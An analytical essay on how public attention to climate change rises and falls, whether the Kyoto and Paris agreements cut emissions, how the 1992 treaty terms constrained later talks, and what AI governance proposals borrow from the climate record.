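Polls on how much people worry about climate change give a very different picture from polls on how they rank it against other issues. In March 2017, 45% of Americans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming, then the highest figure since Gallup began asking the question in 1989. Three months later, President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2019) cites an Ipsos/Reuters poll taken after the announcement, in which Americans still ranked terrorism, health care, the economy and immigration above the environment.

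Climate change ranked below some other environmental concerns in Gallup's 2026 survey. UPI (2026) reported that 44% of respondents worried a great deal about it, compared with 50% for polluted lakes and rivers and 46% for the environmental impact of AI data centres.

Asking people whether they worry about warming reminds them of it. In another survey, Gallup avoids this by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. The share who name the environment or climate change has nearly always been below 10%, even in years of heavy news coverage. In Britain, where the pollster Ipsos lets people name several issues, the share reached 40% during the Glasgow summit in November 2021 and then fell.

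People may also keep quiet about climate change because they think others don't care. In 2021 and 2022 the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, and 89% wanted their government to do more. But on average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would give the 1%.

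Respondents whose guess about others' willingness was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to be willing themselves. If this link were causal, and better information closed the whole 26-point gap between guessed and actual willingness, willingness would rise by about 12 points. The link may not be causal, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Saying yes to a pollster is also free, although in an American sample those who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no.

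Americans have also become more pessimistic about whether countries will do enough about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 62% expected the United States and other countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects, up nine points. Among Democrats, the figure rose by 18 points in four years, to 69%. Voters who expect failure may care a great deal about the issue and still see little point in basing their vote on it.

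### Three waves of attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which attention to a public problem rises and falls.

1. A problem exists, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. The public discovers it, often through a dramatic event, and believes that society can solve it quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
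4. Interest declines as some people lose heart and others get bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. The problem enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs expected this pattern when most people do not suffer from a problem day to day, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting in itself. Climate change meets these conditions quite well.

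The first wave of public attention to climate change came in 1988. On 23 June, during a heatwave and one of the worst American droughts since the 1930s, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming was not a natural variation. His testimony made the front page of the New York Times. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The share of Americans who told pollsters they had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from about 39% in 1986 to 58% in September 1988.

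The weather alone does not explain this. In 1980 an American heatwave killed more than a thousand people without making carbon dioxide a political issue. In 1988 a credible scientist was also willing to link the heat to carbon dioxide, and senators wanted to hear him. The Toronto conference, which proposed the 20% cut, opened four days after he spoke, but its organisers had planned it long before the heatwave.

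Public attention faded in the early 1990s. In April 1995 the environmental scientist Donella Meadows complained that journalists now discussed the environment on only one obligatory day a year. She also predicted that attention would cycle back and the environment would "be hot again" (Meadows, 1995).

Climate change drew public attention in 2006 and 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a new IPCC report came out. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about it reached 41% in 2007. By March 2008 it was 37%, close to its 1989 level, and Gallup concluded that years of publicity had produced no lasting rise. By 2011 it had fallen to 25%. An essay published by Common Dreams (2009) argued that Gore had probably influenced elites much more than the public. American news coverage followed a similar rise and fall, according to an interview with Brulle, the sociologist who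 studied climate lobbying, reprinted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). It peaked in 2007 and 2008, then fell back to about its 2002 level.

However, news coverage and worry do not always move together. The share of Americans who worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming was highest in 2000, at 72%, well before Gore's film, and had dropped to 51% by 2004, according to Gallup's *Americans' Worries About Global Warming Up Slightly*.

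The third wave is usually dated to 2018 and 2019, when Greta Thunberg's school strikes spread around the world and Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London. The share of Americans worried about climate change had already jumped in 2017. It reached 46% in 2020 and has stayed close to that since, apart from a dip to 39% in 2023.

The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), which draws on 131 newspapers and broadcasters, found that climate coverage in 2025 was 38% below its 2021 record. In the first half of 2026, newspapers published almost a third fewer climate stories than a year earlier. These counts can miss articles about heat pumps or "net zero" that never mention climate change, so the true fall may be smaller. But Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale University's climate polling, agrees that people are hearing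 less about the subject. He thinks climate remains about as high a priority for voters as before, but that issues such as the war with Iran have "leapfrogged over it".

Downs's cycle therefore fits the first two waves better than the third. After the third wave, attention faded but worry did not.

### Whether people have a limited supply of worry

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to environmental risks in the 1990s, is one possible explanation for the declines. People can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. If that is right, any recession, war or epidemic will weaken support for climate policy.

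The recession that began in December 2007 seemed to confirm this view. American worry about warming fell to 28% in March 2010. Gallup's *In U.S., Many Environmental Issues at 20-Year-Low Concern* (2010) found that worry had also fallen over the previous year on all seven other environmental problems in the survey. The possible reasons it gave included economic anxiety and a belief among Americans that the environment was improving.

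Mildenberger and a co-author tested whether the people whose finances suffered were the ones who stopped worrying, which national averages cannot show. They used a survey that asked 1,043 Americans the same questions in 2008 and again in 2011. A person's own losses and the state of the local economy were both poor predictors of a decline in belief in climate change or in support for making it a priority. According to E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, support for climate policy fell where members of Congress had voted against environmental measures. Mildenberger also pointed out that Republicans had backed John McCain's climate policies in the 2008 campaign but were denouncing climate science as a hoax a year later.

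A later analysis of a larger panel partly revived the economic explanation. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) reports that the economy affected climate concern, but only among people in the labour force. Concern barely changed among retired people and others outside the labour force, which may be why some earlier studies found no effect.

The pandemic was a harder test, because a new and frightening threat appeared within weeks. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, their answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the risk to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.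 Of the respondents, 55% considered climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% considered COVID-19 the bigger threat.

Attention to climate change, unlike worry about it, fell during the pandemic. Before the pandemic, 0.145% of British tweets with a location attached contained the word "climate", and from March to August 2020 0.064% did. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they also paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less.

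So people's attention is probably finite, though their capacity for worry may not be. Worry alone is of limited help to climate campaigners, because politicians are more likely to act on what voters are discussing than on worries voters would report in a poll.

### What moves attention

Politicians seem to have a large influence on public concern about climate change. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010 and compared it with several possible causes. Signals from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but it largely followed those two. Publishing scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none. The Journalist's Resource adds that concern rose most with statements by Democrats in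 Congress and fell most with Republican votes.

The study covers only 36 quarters, which is very little data for separating so many causes. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, none of the causes remained statistically significant. They give technical reasons for leaving that variable out, but their result depends on that choice. Politicians also read polls, so some of the influence probably runs from voters to Congress.

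The long-run split between the parties is stronger evidence that political leaders matter. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats attributed warming mainly to human activity, and by 2026 the figures were 28% and 90%. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) found that party loyalty predicted environmental concern better in 2010 than in 2000 or 1990. Only 6% of Republicans now worry a great deal about warming, a record low. The recent high in national worry therefore comes from Democrats and independents, and Republican politicians have little reason to respond to it.

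Many people expected unusual weather to draw the public's attention to climate change even if politicians did not. Researchers have found mostly small effects. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched American polls to local temperatures and found that for every 1.7°C the past week was warmer than normal, people were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming, though the effect soon wore off.

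Larger shifts in worry about climate change may have causes other than the weather. Gallup notes that worry rose by at least five points in 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years in which most Americans reported an unusually warm winter. But Trump also took office in January 2017, and Democrats may have been reacting to him. Nearby disasters can have a larger effect than the weather. Chad Hazlett and Mildenberger found that support for environmental ballot measures was five or six points higher among Californians who lived within five kilometres of a recent wildfire, though almost entirely in Democratic areas.

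The wider literature is mixed. According to *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a review of 73 papers found that some linked weather to climate opinion and many did not, and that the best-designed studies were especially likely to find no link. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* quotes another review, which concluded that the relationship "still remains unclear".

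The European heatwave of June 2026 shows that a disaster may add little to climate coverage when other news competes with it. Britain broke its June temperature record and France had its hottest day on record. Climate coverage in European newspapers rose by 26% from May but was still 34% below June 2025.

### Peaks of attention and dates of commitments

If public attention built up until governments had to act, the main climate commitments should have come when attention peaked or soon after. Gallup has the longest polling series for checking this. It covers only the United States, but American consent was the hardest to get.

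| Event | Attention at the time | Americans who worried "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, Noordwijk: no date for stabilising emissions | First peak | 35% |
| 1997, Kyoto: binding limits for industrialised countries | Low | 24% |
| 2009, Copenhagen: a political statement without legal standing | Falling since 2007, apart from coverage of the summit itself | 33% in March, 28% a year later |
| 2015, Paris: national pledges | Moderate | 32% |
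| 2019–2021: net-zero pledges | Third peak, interrupted by the pandemic | 43% to 46% |
| 2026, Antalya: no pact | Worry high, news coverage falling | 44% |

The timing of climate agreements poorly matches the peaks in public attention. Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol seven years after the first peak ended, when American worry about climate change was at the lowest level Gallup has recorded. The Paris Agreement came eight years after the second peak. The Berlin Mandate, which started the Kyoto talks, was agreed in the month Meadows complained that journalists had dropped the subject.

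Low public attention may still be one reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol after negotiating it. Few voters punished President Clinton for never submitting it to the Senate, or the senators who had ruled it out. If low attention did contribute, governments can reach an agreement with little public attention but need more to carry out its expensive parts.

High public attention often led to little action. During the first peak in attention, the United States did not accept a date for stabilizing emissions at Noordwijk. After the second peak, the 2009 bill to cap American emissions died in the Senate. Fox News (2010) suggested that falling public concern could help explain the loss of urgency. The bill's failure as concern fell is the best American evidence for the view, but the recession and the Republican turn against climate policy came at the same time, and both would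 have hurt the bill even if concern had stayed high.

The net-zero pledges fit the theory best. A country with a net-zero target promises to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits, usually by 2050. Britain wrote its target into law in June 2019, two months after Extinction Rebellion's largest protests in London, and most EU leaders endorsed the same goal that December. But Britain only had to tighten the binding limits that Parliament had adopted in November 2008, during a banking crisis.

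China, Japan and South Korea made their net-zero pledges in autumn 2020, when COVID-19 dominated the news. Public attention to climate change had fallen in China, as elsewhere, and the Chinese government does not have to win elections. Diplomacy and the prospects of Chinese clean-energy firms are more plausible reasons for its pledge than public attention. Most net-zero targets also fall due decades after the leaders who set them leave office, so those leaders give up very little by setting them.

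Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In the 125-country survey, countries where more people thought that others should fight warming had passed more climate laws, but the correlation was only 0.20, so this opinion alone accounts for about 4% of the variation in the number of laws.

A weaker version of the theory fits the evidence better. Public attention may start a process that produces results only after the attention has faded. The talks that produced the 1992 convention opened just after the first peak in attention. In December 2007, at the end of the second peak, governments meeting in Bali set the deadline that led to the Copenhagen summit. But this version can't be disproved unless it limits the length of the delay, because every agreement follows some peak.

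Downs expected that the institutions people create while a problem is popular would often outlast their interest in it. The climate convention fits this closely. Its negotiators had required the first conference of the parties to review whether the industrialised countries' commitments were adequate. That review led to the Berlin Mandate in 1995, when hardly anyone outside the talks was paying attention.

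## The view that weak early agreements were worth making

Defenders of weak early agreements think the climate treaties have often worked like the convention's review clause, which placed no burden on the governments that signed it but led to talks on binding limits. Governments that refuse limits may still agree to count their emissions, meet every year and reconsider limits later, and each of these makes further steps easier.

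Whether weak early agreements were worth making depends on what else governments could have done. A weak treaty has to achieve very little to be better than none. It looks much worse if governments could instead have agreed on a stronger treaty, or on several narrower ones that worked, at the time.

### What a treaty without limits provides

Nearly every state joined the convention because it demanded little, and the emission inventories it required made later limits possible. Kyoto's targets were percentages of 1990 emissions, so a country could not work out its limit without knowing what it had emitted that year.

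The annual conferences gave governments a place to bring offers when they were ready. When the United States and China jointly announced their emissions targets in November 2014, the talks that led to the Paris Agreement were already under way. Under that agreement, a government that can promise little today has to make a new pledge in five years, when clean energy may be cheaper and domestic opposition weaker.

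Universal membership also helped countries that have little power elsewhere. In *Beyond the Paris Rulebook*, Franczak and Naseem (2025) credit a campaign by small island states for the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement. They add that the International Court of Justice, relying heavily on IPCC assessments, has since treated action on climate change as a legal duty. But they warn that governments may pledge less if judges start to treat pledges as binding.

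The negotiators of 1992 had good reason to expect a weak agreement to lead to a stronger one. The ozone treaty of 1985 also contained no limits, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later.

### How early movers lower the cost for later ones

The political scientist Thomas Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, gives the theoretical argument for starting with little. He thinks that climate policy differs from the standard free-riding model in three ways. Cutting emissions often brings benefits at home, such as cleaner air or a new industry. Countries differ greatly in how much they value these benefits and in what the cuts cost them. And action today makes later action cheaper, because manufacturers learn by producing. In his model, a country's gain from acting is

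v(P(A)) − c(a) + b(a)

where a is the country's own action and A is everyone's action together. P(A) is the protection of the climate that results, v is how much the country values it, c is the cost of acting and b is the private benefit. The standard model leaves out b and treats the others as fixed. In Hale's model the cost falls as action accumulates, while the private benefit and the value that countries place on protecting the climate both rise.

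Suppose ten countries would each switch to clean power if the extra cost were no higher than the benefit at home. The benefit is 10 in the first country, 9 in the second and so on down to 1. The extra cost starts at 10 and falls by 1 whenever a country switches. The first country switches at 10, which lowers the cost to 9, so the second switches too, and eventually all ten switch without a treaty or a penalty. If each switch lowered the cost by only 0.5, the second country would face a cost of 9.5 for a benefit of 9, and only the first would switch. Without the first country, none would switch, because the cost would stay at 10 and no other country's benefit is above 9.

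Having more countries makes cooperation harder in Barrett's model but can make it easier in Hale's, because a larger group is more likely to include a few very keen members and less likely to have a wide gap between one country's threshold and the next.

Hale's main example is wind power. In the 1980s California installed more of it than anywhere else and bought turbines from Danish firms, which persuaded their government to subsidise wind in Denmark. Germany took the lead in the 1990s, and its large market helped make turbines cheaper and gave Chinese manufacturers customers. Between 1970 and 2000 California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies for wind power, and its cost fell by 85%. Although neither is known for environmental idealism, China and Texas later installed more wind power than the pioneers.

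This is good evidence that early action is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that early agreements are. California and Denmark started before the climate convention existed, and the oil crises of the 1970s gave Denmark a reason unrelated to the climate. Hale's argument also depends on the claim that institutions such as the Paris Agreement recruit first movers and spread what they learn. Melnick found that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together over time, as Hale would expect, though this could also happen because technology got cheaper everywhere at once.

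Sharing technology can also reduce a treaty's membership. In a model described by the London School of Economics, 40% fewer countries join an agreement if its members share clean energy innovations with outsiders, although the outsiders later adopt the technology anyway. The consensus rule also gives a veto to governments that may never cooperate. Hale accepts that some, such as corrupt regimes with large oil reserves, may value a stable climate so little that no amount of action by others would persuade them.

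### The case for something narrower

Barrett's coalition model suggests that shallow treaties don't lead to deeper ones, even when governments describe them as a first step. In the model, years of meetings and emissions inventories don't change what a country gains by staying out of a deep treaty.

Kyoto was the stronger treaty, but it added little. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, but it could miss that limit as well. An excess of 100 tonnes would become 130 in the second period and 169 in the third, with no final deadline for making it up. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites Barrett's argument that failing to comply over two periods could amount to postponing action indefinitely.

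Simon Sharpe, a former British civil servant who worked on the 2021 Glasgow summit, objects to the whole strategy. Prospect's *Why climate diplomacy isn’t saving the planet* (2023) quotes him calling global emissions negotiations "remarkably ineffective". In *A Foreseeable Failure* (2023), a chapter of his book *Five Times Faster*, he argues that the first twenty years of climate negotiations were "guaranteed to fail" because governments tried to solve a very complex problem with a single, legally binding agreement. He writes that diplomats have succeeded in trade and security by splitting a problem into manageable parts and strengthening agreements as interests converged.

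Sharpe told an audience at Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy that each sector should have its own institution, made up of the countries that matter most in it. For instance, a few countries make most of the world's steel, and they could agree on standards for clean steel without waiting for nearly 200 governments to settle everything else.

Sharpe therefore also wants to start small and build, but he would begin with a few countries taking on real duties in one sector, rather than with every country and almost no duties, as the convention did. The two approaches can coexist. A CSaP reading group on his book concluded that smaller coalitions were worth trying while the global talks continued, and the Breakthrough Agenda, a set of sector goals to which he devotes a chapter, began at one of the annual climate conferences.

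But narrow agreements can be weak too. At Glasgow in 2021, more than a hundred countries pledged to cut methane emissions by 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' policies, reports in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) that methane emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023. China, India and Russia, three of the largest emitters of methane, never signed. Sharpe could fairly say that he didn't have this kind of agreement in mind, since it lacked the countries that mattered most, but getting those countries to join is the difficult part however an agreement is designed.

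### What Kyoto changed

All 36 countries that fully took part in the Kyoto Protocol formally complied with it for 2008 to 2012, according to the final emissions data analysed in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their limits and made up the difference by buying credits or allowances. *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016) puts their combined excess at only around 1% of the average annual emissions that Kyoto capped.

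Together the 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but most of that took little effort. Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries had limits based on 1990, just before their economies collapsed, so they were far below their limits from the start. Negotiators called this surplus "hot air", and Shishlov and colleagues put it at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Favourable rules for counting forests added another 0.4 billion. The countries would still have complied as a group if they had lost only one of these advantages, but without both they would have missed their target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year.

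The count also excludes the United States and Canada, the two countries that would have found compliance hardest. A treaty that members can leave tends to have an excellent compliance record because members that expect to fail leave.

The economist Michael Grubb argues in *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets* (2016) that the protocol had a substantial effect. Emissions in the EU and Japan were at least 20% below the central projections made after 1997. Complying cost the EU less than 0.1% of its output, between a quarter and a tenth of what many experts had predicted. But forecasters could not have foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, which cut industrial output in both places. The low cost might mean either that climate policy was cheap or that countries needed little of it.

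To measure Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. Some earlier studies compared countries with and without limits, before and after the treaty, and concluded that it had cut CO2 emissions by 7 to 10%. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that this effect is spurious. Emissions in industrialised countries were already fairly flat before Kyoto, while those in most other countries were rising. If both trends had continued, the gap between the groups would have kept growing, and researchers using this kind of comparison would have attributed the growth to the treaty.

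Almer and Winkler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2017, built a separate comparison for each of 15 large Western emitters.

1. They took places that never had a Kyoto limit. One version used middle- and high-income countries outside the industrialised group, and the other used American states.
2. For Canada, say, they found the weighted mix of these places that best matched Canada's emissions and economy before it ratified in 2002. This mix is a "synthetic Canada".
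3. They compared the real Canada's later emissions with those of the synthetic one.
4. They repeated the exercise for 19 places without limits, where the true effect must be zero. They counted a result for Canada as significant only if its gap, relative to how well the match had fitted beforehand, was larger than all 19 others.

Canada's emissions stayed within 3% of those of the synthetic Canada built from other countries. Compared with the synthetic Canada built from American states, they ranged from 5% lower to 13% higher. Of the 15 countries in the main analysis, only Belgium emitted significantly less than its synthetic counterpart, and only in 2005. Most of the significant differences were cases where the real country emitted more. By 2010, Norway's emissions exceeded those of a synthetic Norway built from American states by an amount equal to 77% of Norway's emissions at ratification.

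Kyoto obviously did not raise Norway's emissions by that much. Recession and cheap shale gas reduced American emissions from about 2008, so the American states were probably a poor guide to what Norway would have emitted without Kyoto. With errors this large, Almer and Winkler could easily have missed an effect of a few per cent in any one country. Their data also stop in 2010, two years before the end of the period Kyoto's limits covered.

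*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) tries to solve the same problem with a related method and gets a different answer. In an interview, Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun explains the basic idea using a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of similar countries without emissions limits. Her version first uses countries without limits to estimate a few common trends in emissions. It then uses each Kyoto country's earlier record to estimate how closely it follows those trends, and projects its emissions forward. She averages the results across the Kyoto countries to make a small effect easier to detect, and finds that emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the protocol.

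The choice of comparison countries probably explains more of the disagreement than averaging does, because on average Almer and Winkler's countries did no better than their comparisons either. The best estimate is a cut of between zero and about 7%. Countries with Kyoto limits produced roughly a fifth of the world's emissions by then, so even a 7% cut is less than 2% of the global total, and some of those emissions may have moved abroad with the factories.

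### What Paris changed

Researchers can't use these methods on the Paris Agreement because almost every country joined, leaving too few outsiders to compare with. They mostly look at how projections of future warming have changed, such as those the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes every year. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that UNEP's projection under existing policies had fallen by about 1°C since 2015. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) give more recent figures.

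| Projection of warming by 2100 | Under existing policies | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2015 | About 3.8°C (inferred from the later fall) | – |
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C, or 2.1°C with long-term targets |

A fall of 1°C is large, but small changes from year to year mean little. In UNEP's 2025 report, 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method. Climate Action Tracker says progress has essentially stalled for five years, and attributes the latest rise in its own figure mostly to better data.

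Emissions have not yet started to fall. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 added 7.2 billion.

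UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid overshooting 1.5°C of warming. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot as small as possible, and by 24% to keep warming below 2°C. The new national pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

### How much of this was cheap solar power

In 2025 UNEP said the Paris Agreement had played a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But solar power became far cheaper over the same years, and nobody seems to have separated its effect from the agreement's.

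The timing suggests that Paris did not start the fall in solar costs. Hale cites a 75% drop in the cost of solar cells between 2010 and 2015, before the agreement took effect. The decline continued, and by the mid-2020s electricity from a new large solar plant cost about a tenth of what it had in 2010. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the growth of solar and wind power since Paris has continuously beaten even the most optimistic forecasts. Some of the improvement since 2015 therefore comes from correcting forecasts that were too pessimistic about technology, and would have happened under any treaty.

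The case that Kyoto helped is slightly stronger. Germany did more than any other country to create the early market for solar panels, by guaranteeing their owners a high price for the electricity. Its first law guaranteeing a price took effect in 1991, before the climate convention existed. Much more generous solar payments began in 2000, after Germany had accepted a 21% cut as its share of the EU's Kyoto limit. The limit may have made those payments easier to justify, but German governments had other motives, including jobs and opposition to nuclear power. Chinese manufacturers then brought prices down much further, with support from a government that had no Kyoto limit.

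The effect of the Paris Agreement is easier to see in long-term promises. The agreement set a goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and by 2025 net-zero pledges covered about 70% of global emissions. In Climate Action Tracker's projections, counting long-term targets lowers expected warming from 2.6°C to 2.1°C, but that reduction depends on later governments keeping the promises.

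Cheap technology probably accounts for more of the improvement since 2015 than the treaty does. The two also affect each other. A government can pledge more when clean power costs less, and companies may build more factories if they expect governments to keep tightening their pledges. Hale's theory predicts this interaction, so it is hard to test the theory by asking how much each contributed.

### The price of delay

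Warming depends mainly on total CO2 emissions over time, so each year of delay uses up part of a fixed budget. Suppose the world can emit only 20 more years' worth at today's rate. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they average half of today's rate, so the world has 40 years to reach zero and must cut 2.5% of today's emissions each year. If emissions first stay level for ten years, half the budget is gone, and the world has 20 years to reach zero and must cut 5% a year. After another five years of delay, it has ten years and must cut 10% a year.

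UNEP did a more realistic version of this calculation in its 2019 report, comparing a start in 2010 with one in 2020. Its 2026 report compares a start in 2019 with one in 2025.

| Report | Goal | Start of cuts | Average cut needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2019 | 2°C | 2010 | 0.7% |
| UNEP, 2019 | 2°C | 2020 | 2.7% |
| UNEP, 2019 | 1.5°C | 2010 | 3.3% |
| UNEP, 2019 | 1.5°C | 2020 | 7.6% |
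| UNEP, 2026 | 1.5°C, exceeded by no more than 0.1°C | 2019 | 5.0% |
| UNEP, 2026 | A peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then back to 1.5°C by 2100 | 2025 | 5.7% |

The two reports use different scenarios, so their figures are not directly comparable. In the 2026 report, warming peaks higher despite the faster cuts, and people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. UNEP estimates that every further five years at current emissions adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

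These harms result from delay, whatever caused it. They count against the early agreements only if governments could have agreed on something better. That seems unlikely in 1992, when the United States would not accept even a date for returning to its earlier emissions. A better agreement is more plausible for hydrofluorocarbons, which governments brought under the Montreal Protocol only in 2016, eight years after Barrett had suggested a separate treaty for industrial gases. Sharpe's criticism applies well to those eight years.

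### What the 1992 terms fixed in place

A weak agreement can still strongly affect later ones if its terms are hard to change. The clearest example is Annex I, the list of industrialised countries based on the OECD's membership in 1992. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996, and Singapore and Qatar became richer than many countries on the list, but none of the three was added, so none ever had a Kyoto limit.

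Under Article 4 of the convention, a country is added to the list of industrialised countries only if it agrees. A few, such as Malta and Cyprus, have asked to join the list, but most have good reason not to. Turkey, an OECD member, was put on that list in 1992 and also on a second list, of richer countries that had to help pay for action elsewhere. It joined the convention only after the members agreed in 2001 to remove it from the second list.

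The division became less realistic every year. Franczak and Naseem write that rich countries produced 70% of the greenhouse gases accumulated in the atmosphere, but that developing economies now produce more than 63% of annual emissions. Kyoto copied the 1992 list, and this gave its American opponents their main argument. Governments did not agree until 2015 that every country should make a pledge, and they still argue about whether countries outside the old list should pay.

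The 1992 climate treaty's list of developed countries may have been justified despite the damage it did, because China and India would probably not have joined a treaty that treated them like the United States. The negotiators could have reduced that damage by letting the list change automatically, for instance when a country's income per person passed a certain level.

The consensus rule is a similar accident. The convention requires members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. At the first conference in 1995, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed a rule allowing decisions by majority vote. Members have used the draft rules without the voting section ever since, so nearly every decision needs consensus, including a decision to stop requiring it. In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed amending the convention to allow votes as a last resort, but the other members did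 not adopt the proposal.

Chairs have sometimes got around the consensus rule. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared consensus while Bolivia was still objecting. But overruling Saudi Arabia or the EU is much harder, as the failure at Antalya showed. Franczak and Naseem think that consensus slows the talks and sometimes reduces the outcome to what the least willing member will accept. They are also wary of moving decisions to smaller, faster bodies, because the small island states, which slow progress would hurt most, could lose much of their influence there.

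## The case for reading AI policy through the climate record

No AI treaty yet contains a list like Annex I or depends on a voting rule like the one that blocked the Antalya pact, so governments could still avoid both. Writers on AI therefore look to the climate talks for lessons on how to begin, but the lessons they draw partly conflict.

In a 2022 report on the risk from power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used climate change as evidence that a danger can be well known for decades and still go unsolved. The example counts against the expectation that governments will deal with dangerous AI once they recognise the danger. The record since 1992 supports Carlsmith, but a single case shows only that such failure is possible, and governments acted much faster on ozone. Estimating how likely failure is for AI requires knowing whether AI more closely resembles climate change or ozone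 depletion.

### Start early, start loose or wait for a crisis

Perlo (2025) wants governments to open talks on binding AI agreements immediately. The Paris Agreement took 21 climate conferences to produce and its targets are non-binding, and AI is developing much faster than the planet is warming. *After Paris* also notes that governments agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate limits, years before the scientific consensus reached its later strength.

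But governments negotiated the climate treaties fairly quickly, writing the 1992 convention in about 16 months and the Kyoto Protocol in less than three years. Getting the United States and China to accept any limits took decades, and an earlier start would have helped only if it had changed what those governments wanted. Perlo's other lesson has better support. He thinks Kyoto's negotiators were too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify, and the Senate's 95 to 0 vote supports him.

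In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (August 2026), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes an agreement that starts with voluntary commitments and tightens through regular reviews. She would add testing and verification borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation. Her proposals include mandatory incident reports, independent tests of dangerous systems, and political bodies that can impose consequences on governments that ignore their commitments.

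This is much more demanding than the Paris Agreement. Nearly every country joined Paris, but an agreement with inspections would probably attract fewer. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China will not accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. They add that the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty. If they are right, Palacio's agreement would have to start without verification or without the two countries that matter most.

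Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* identifies another weakness in the Paris model. Governments are supposed to press each other to do more, but a government behind on its own pledge has good reason not to criticise others.

Another proposal takes the Montreal Protocol as its model. Governments would write measurable capability thresholds into law, and developers would have to meet set conditions before releasing a model that crossed one. Countries that left the agreement would lose something valuable, such as access to members' markets. The climate record strongly supports penalizing withdrawal. Countries have left Kyoto and Paris without penalty, while Montreal's trade ban gave its members a reason to stay.

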